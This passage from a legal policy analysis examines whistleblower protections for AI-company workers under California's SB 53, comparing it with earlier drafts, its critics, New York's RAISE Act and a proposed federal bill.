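She can still argue that she is legally an employee. LawAI thinks this argument might work for contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts. She can also use a reporting system at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. But the law does not protect her from losing her contract if she uses it, and most kinds of reportable incident involve harm that has already occurred.

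Only the July text protected board members as such. SB 1047 and the March draft covered corporate officers, so they would have protected a director who was also chief executive, but not an outside director.

Some of these answers depend on the size of the danger. If the weapon could kill 80 people, the March draft would protect none of the four, while the enacted law would protect the evaluator. If it could kill or seriously injure only 40, no version of SB 53 in the table would protect a report that described only the danger. SB 1047 might have, because it referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number.

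### Who is a covered employee?

The evaluator clearly qualifies as a "covered employee" because assessing danger is her job, but other employees cannot be so sure that they do. LawAI describes a broad reading of the term that includes a large share of a company's staff, and a narrow one that includes only its safety team, or even only the team members who deal with catastrophic risk. It expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, though a court may have to decide.

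The broad reading has good support in the text. The law defines a critical safety incident twice. The transparency chapter's definition, which determines what companies must report to the state, covers the theft of a model only if it causes death or injury. The whistleblower chapter's definition also covers theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". A security engineer who guards a model's weights can argue that losing the weights is itself a loss of property, which gives her a better claim to protection than she would have under the transparency chapter's definition.

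The whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to foundation models of any size, which supports Wiener's view that covered employees may report dangers from smaller models.

However, a covered employee may see a danger that the danger ground does not cover. Someone responsible for preventing a loss of control that could injure one person is a covered employee. But if she foresees an accident that would kill five people, she cannot report it under that ground and would need to find a breach of the transparency duties or some other law.

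An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a danger, but she must actually be a covered employee. If she is wrong about her status, she could lose her case even if she was right about the danger. Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, but a company that does so with a poster rather than individual letters will not show whom it considers covered.

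Workers may also have trouble finding out whether the law binds their employer. On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough to need an anonymous reporting process. There may be others, because outsiders often cannot verify how much computing power a company has used. Greenberg Traurig wrote that technological advances may bring many models above the law's computing threshold in the coming years, so the number may have grown since January.

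### What the critics argue

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton University researcher Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal reporting process and the duty to tell workers about their rights. But she thought the law left out too many qualified people, including contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose jobs do not involve safety incidents. She expected its definitions to cause long, expensive lawsuits and discourage people from coming forward.

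Two groups that had supported early versions of SB 53 were also disappointed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said narrower coverage endangered the public as well as the workers who lost protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had supported the bill partly because its whistleblower provisions were broad. She said the final law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another on AI safety.

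The text supports their main complaint. Three of the four people in the example cannot safely report a danger that breaks no law, although all four could have under the July version of the bill.

Some of the critics' other claims are mistaken. The Public Press wrote that in early drafts, "any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify". This is right about employees and officers. But SB 1047, the March draft and the July text all protected only those contractors who worked on the relevant risks, and only the July text named board members. The newspaper's comparison table also wrongly lists any contractor or board member as protected under SB 1047.

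The Public Press also claimed that SB 53 offers less protection than SB 1047 "on every measure". SB 53 protects fewer of the workers who might report a danger, but it is stronger in other respects. It lets workers report false safety statements to the state, expressly bans retaliation for reports inside the company, and puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer.

Luskin and the Public Press both misread the list of critical safety incidents as a limit on what workers may report. Luskin wrote that concerns should not have to result in such "dramatic occurrences" to be reportable. When the Public Press asked Wiener in November 2025 whether employees could report a danger before any harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after." SB 53's text supports his answer, though he sounded unsure.

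Rosenberg said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove that a risk would cause the required amount of damage. The law requires only reasonable cause for the worker's belief, a standard that Section 1102.5 also uses and that LawAI considers favorable to whistleblowers. Luskin called the requirement a departure from standard whistleblower law, which is true of the casualty threshold but not of the reasonable-cause standard.

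Rosenberg's practical worry remains, because before reporting, a worker must decide whether a danger is large enough. LawAI made this point more carefully, arguing that the law forces people to estimate a new technology's harms, which nobody can calculate well. It also criticized the requirement that the harm arise from "a single incident". A model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places could fall outside the definition.

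Luskin raised another problem with the exclusion for lawful federal government activity. She gave the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. The exclusion could matter for AI because the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, as the Public Press noted. An evaluator who fears that a model is unsafe for a lawful military use may have no protection under the danger ground.

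### Confidentiality and remedies

LawAI and Luskin both found the law weak on keeping a whistleblower's identity secret. LawAI wrote that the law does not require reports to the Attorney General to be anonymous or confidential. That overlooks the Attorney General's hotline, which SB 53 opens to covered employees. However, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the hotline guarantees callers confidentiality only during the state's initial review.

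LawAI pointed out that companies may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous internal report, especially if only a few employees can use the process, and that the law does not forbid them from trying. An employee may use the internal process if she has a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause, so an honest evaluator with weak evidence could use the process as the law intends, be identified, and lose her job for it.

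The remedies are also uncertain. Luskin was right that the law does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensation or punitive damages. It provides for lawyers' fees and court orders, and lets workers combine these with remedies under other laws. Workers might often still win damages, as LawAI assumed.

LawAI considered a $10,000 fine far too small to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue. Even that fine may not apply in every case, because it comes from Section 1102.5 and the new clause sets none. A company that punished the evaluator for reporting a danger that broke no law could therefore argue that it owed only what she won in court. By comparison, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking its published safety framework (the enacted law's name for a safety protocol).

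Luskin suggested another route for workers the clause leaves out. California courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, and she thought AI employees had significant rights under that rule. But the policy usually has to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. The product engineer could cite SB 53 as evidence that California wants people to report catastrophic risks. Her employer would answer that the legislature deliberately limited the law's protection to other employees, and it is uncertain who would win.

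The Public Press correctly noted that SB 53 does not specifically address companies taking back equity, the main issue in the OpenAI dispute. But it wrongly suggested that a separate rule stops whistleblowers from suing over a fall in a company's share price. That rule only excludes such losses from the $1 billion of damage that can make a risk catastrophic.

### What every employee gained

LawAI gave the law a mixed assessment but called the increase in the number of safety problems workers can report its "major success". Most of that increase came from the new transparency duties, because Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of those duties to a government agency.

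If the company's framework requires two rounds of weapons tests and managers quietly stop after one, the product engineer can now report them. An accountant who finds that the company never paid for the second round can report them too, and a recruiter can report that the company weakened its framework without publishing a reason within 30 days. Any employee may also report that the company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 2024, an employee who reported the skipped round could not have relied on any of these duties.

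Reports that a developer violated its framework may also achieve more than reports of lawful danger. LawAI noted that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so the evaluator might convince the office that a model was dangerous and the office might still not act. If she reports a framework violation instead, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for a penalty. The September narrowing therefore does less harm in practice, though a warning about a lawful danger could still reach the governor or a federal agency with more power to act.

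How much workers gained depends on what their companies promise. A large frontier developer writes its own framework, which must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and decides whether to release a model. If it commits to a specific test and a clear limit, the product engineer can recognize a violation. If it promises only to "consider" the results, she may have nothing to report even when the model is very dangerous. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so their employees gained less. The new law also sets no fine for those companies if they break the shorter list of duties that applies to them.

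SB 53 requires a company to open its anonymous internal reporting process only to covered employees, so the product engineer might have to put her name to an internal report. LawAI thought that all employees could most likely use the process to report violations, with Section 1102.5 protecting them. That section does protect reports to colleagues who can investigate a violation.

### The case for narrow coverage

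Supporters of the enacted clause can argue that it reasonably treats two kinds of report differently. A court can judge a reported violation by comparing the company's conduct with a rule, but to judge a report of a lawful danger, it has to consider a prediction about a new technology. On this view, it makes sense to let any employee report violations but to trust predictions only from people whose job is to make them. LawAI accepted part of this reasoning, writing that people responsible for safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks and will make better-informed reports.

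The quality of reports matters because the state has limited expertise. If the Attorney General's office received hundreds of vague warnings from people outside the safety teams, it could miss an important one.

The protections also put a heavy burden of proof on the company and let a worker seek reinstatement while the case continues. If any employee could get these advantages by predicting a catastrophe, some who expected to be fired would probably try.

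Companies also have secrets worth protecting. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the Public Press that his group took seriously the companies' fear that whistleblowers would drag them "in public or in private". A report about weapons research could do serious damage if it leaked, and a leak becomes more likely as more people are able to make such reports. Finally, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its broader coverage of dangers never protected anyone. A sponsor might reasonably accept a narrower clause to avoid a second veto, although Newsom never publicly objected to either bill's whistleblower clause.

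These arguments are fairly strong against covering every employee for every prediction. The product engineer probably knows less about chemical weapons than the evaluator does, and she can tell the evaluator what she has seen. But the clause does not protect her for telling the evaluator when no law is broken. Telling the evaluator also helps only if the evaluator acts, and the evaluator may depend on the same managers for promotion.

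The arguments do not justify leaving out the freelance tester. She may understand the danger better than anyone on the staff, and the company has already trusted her with its secrets. If expertise is the reason for limiting protection, she should be protected. The July text already excluded contractors who did no risk work, so legislators could have limited protection for employees in the same way and kept it for testers.

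The fear of leaks is also weaker than it first appears. The clause has never protected disclosures to the press or competitors, and workers' reports are exempt from the public records law. In the newspaper's account, Gandhi described a risk of abuse but gave no example. Broader laws in other industries suggest legislators have often accepted that risk. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors as well as employees, and let them report safety hazards that break no law.

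### Wider protection in New York and Congress

New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq. The Public Press reported that New York would protect AI employees through its existing whistleblower law, which covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

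New York's general law is broader than California's special clause. It has no threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, and LawAI wrote that it covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI also wrote that California's general law is narrower than New York's because it leaves out contractors. Under New York law, both the product engineer and the freelance tester would probably be protected for reporting the danger. Two engineers doing the same job for the same company could therefore have different rights in San Francisco and New York City.

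In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As Luskin described it, the bipartisan bill would protect employees and independent contractors who in good faith report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation, without requiring them to prove that anyone had broken the law. Unlike SB 53, it expressly covers people who have already left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo. It would also void agreements that force workers to take disputes to private arbitration, which SB 53 leaves in place. The bill was still a proposal when Luskin wrote in October 2025.

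### The first official reviews

California has not yet had to publish figures on how workers use the clause. The Attorney General's duty to produce a yearly summary begins on January 1, 2027. Until the first summary appears, much of the clause's use could remain unknown to the public, because the reports are exempt from the public records law and companies may settle retaliation claims privately. Even the summary could be hard to interpret, since a small number of reports might mean that companies are behaving well or that workers do not trust the protections.

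The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The whistleblower chapter uses the same definitions of developers, so changing them could bring whole companies under the chapter or remove them from it. The July text would have let the Attorney General change its definition of a large developer by regulation, but the enacted law only lets the department advise.

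That review does not have to consider who counts as a covered employee. The legislature would have to amend the clause to protect the freelance tester again. Wiener, who had recently announced that he was running for Congress, told the Public Press in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.
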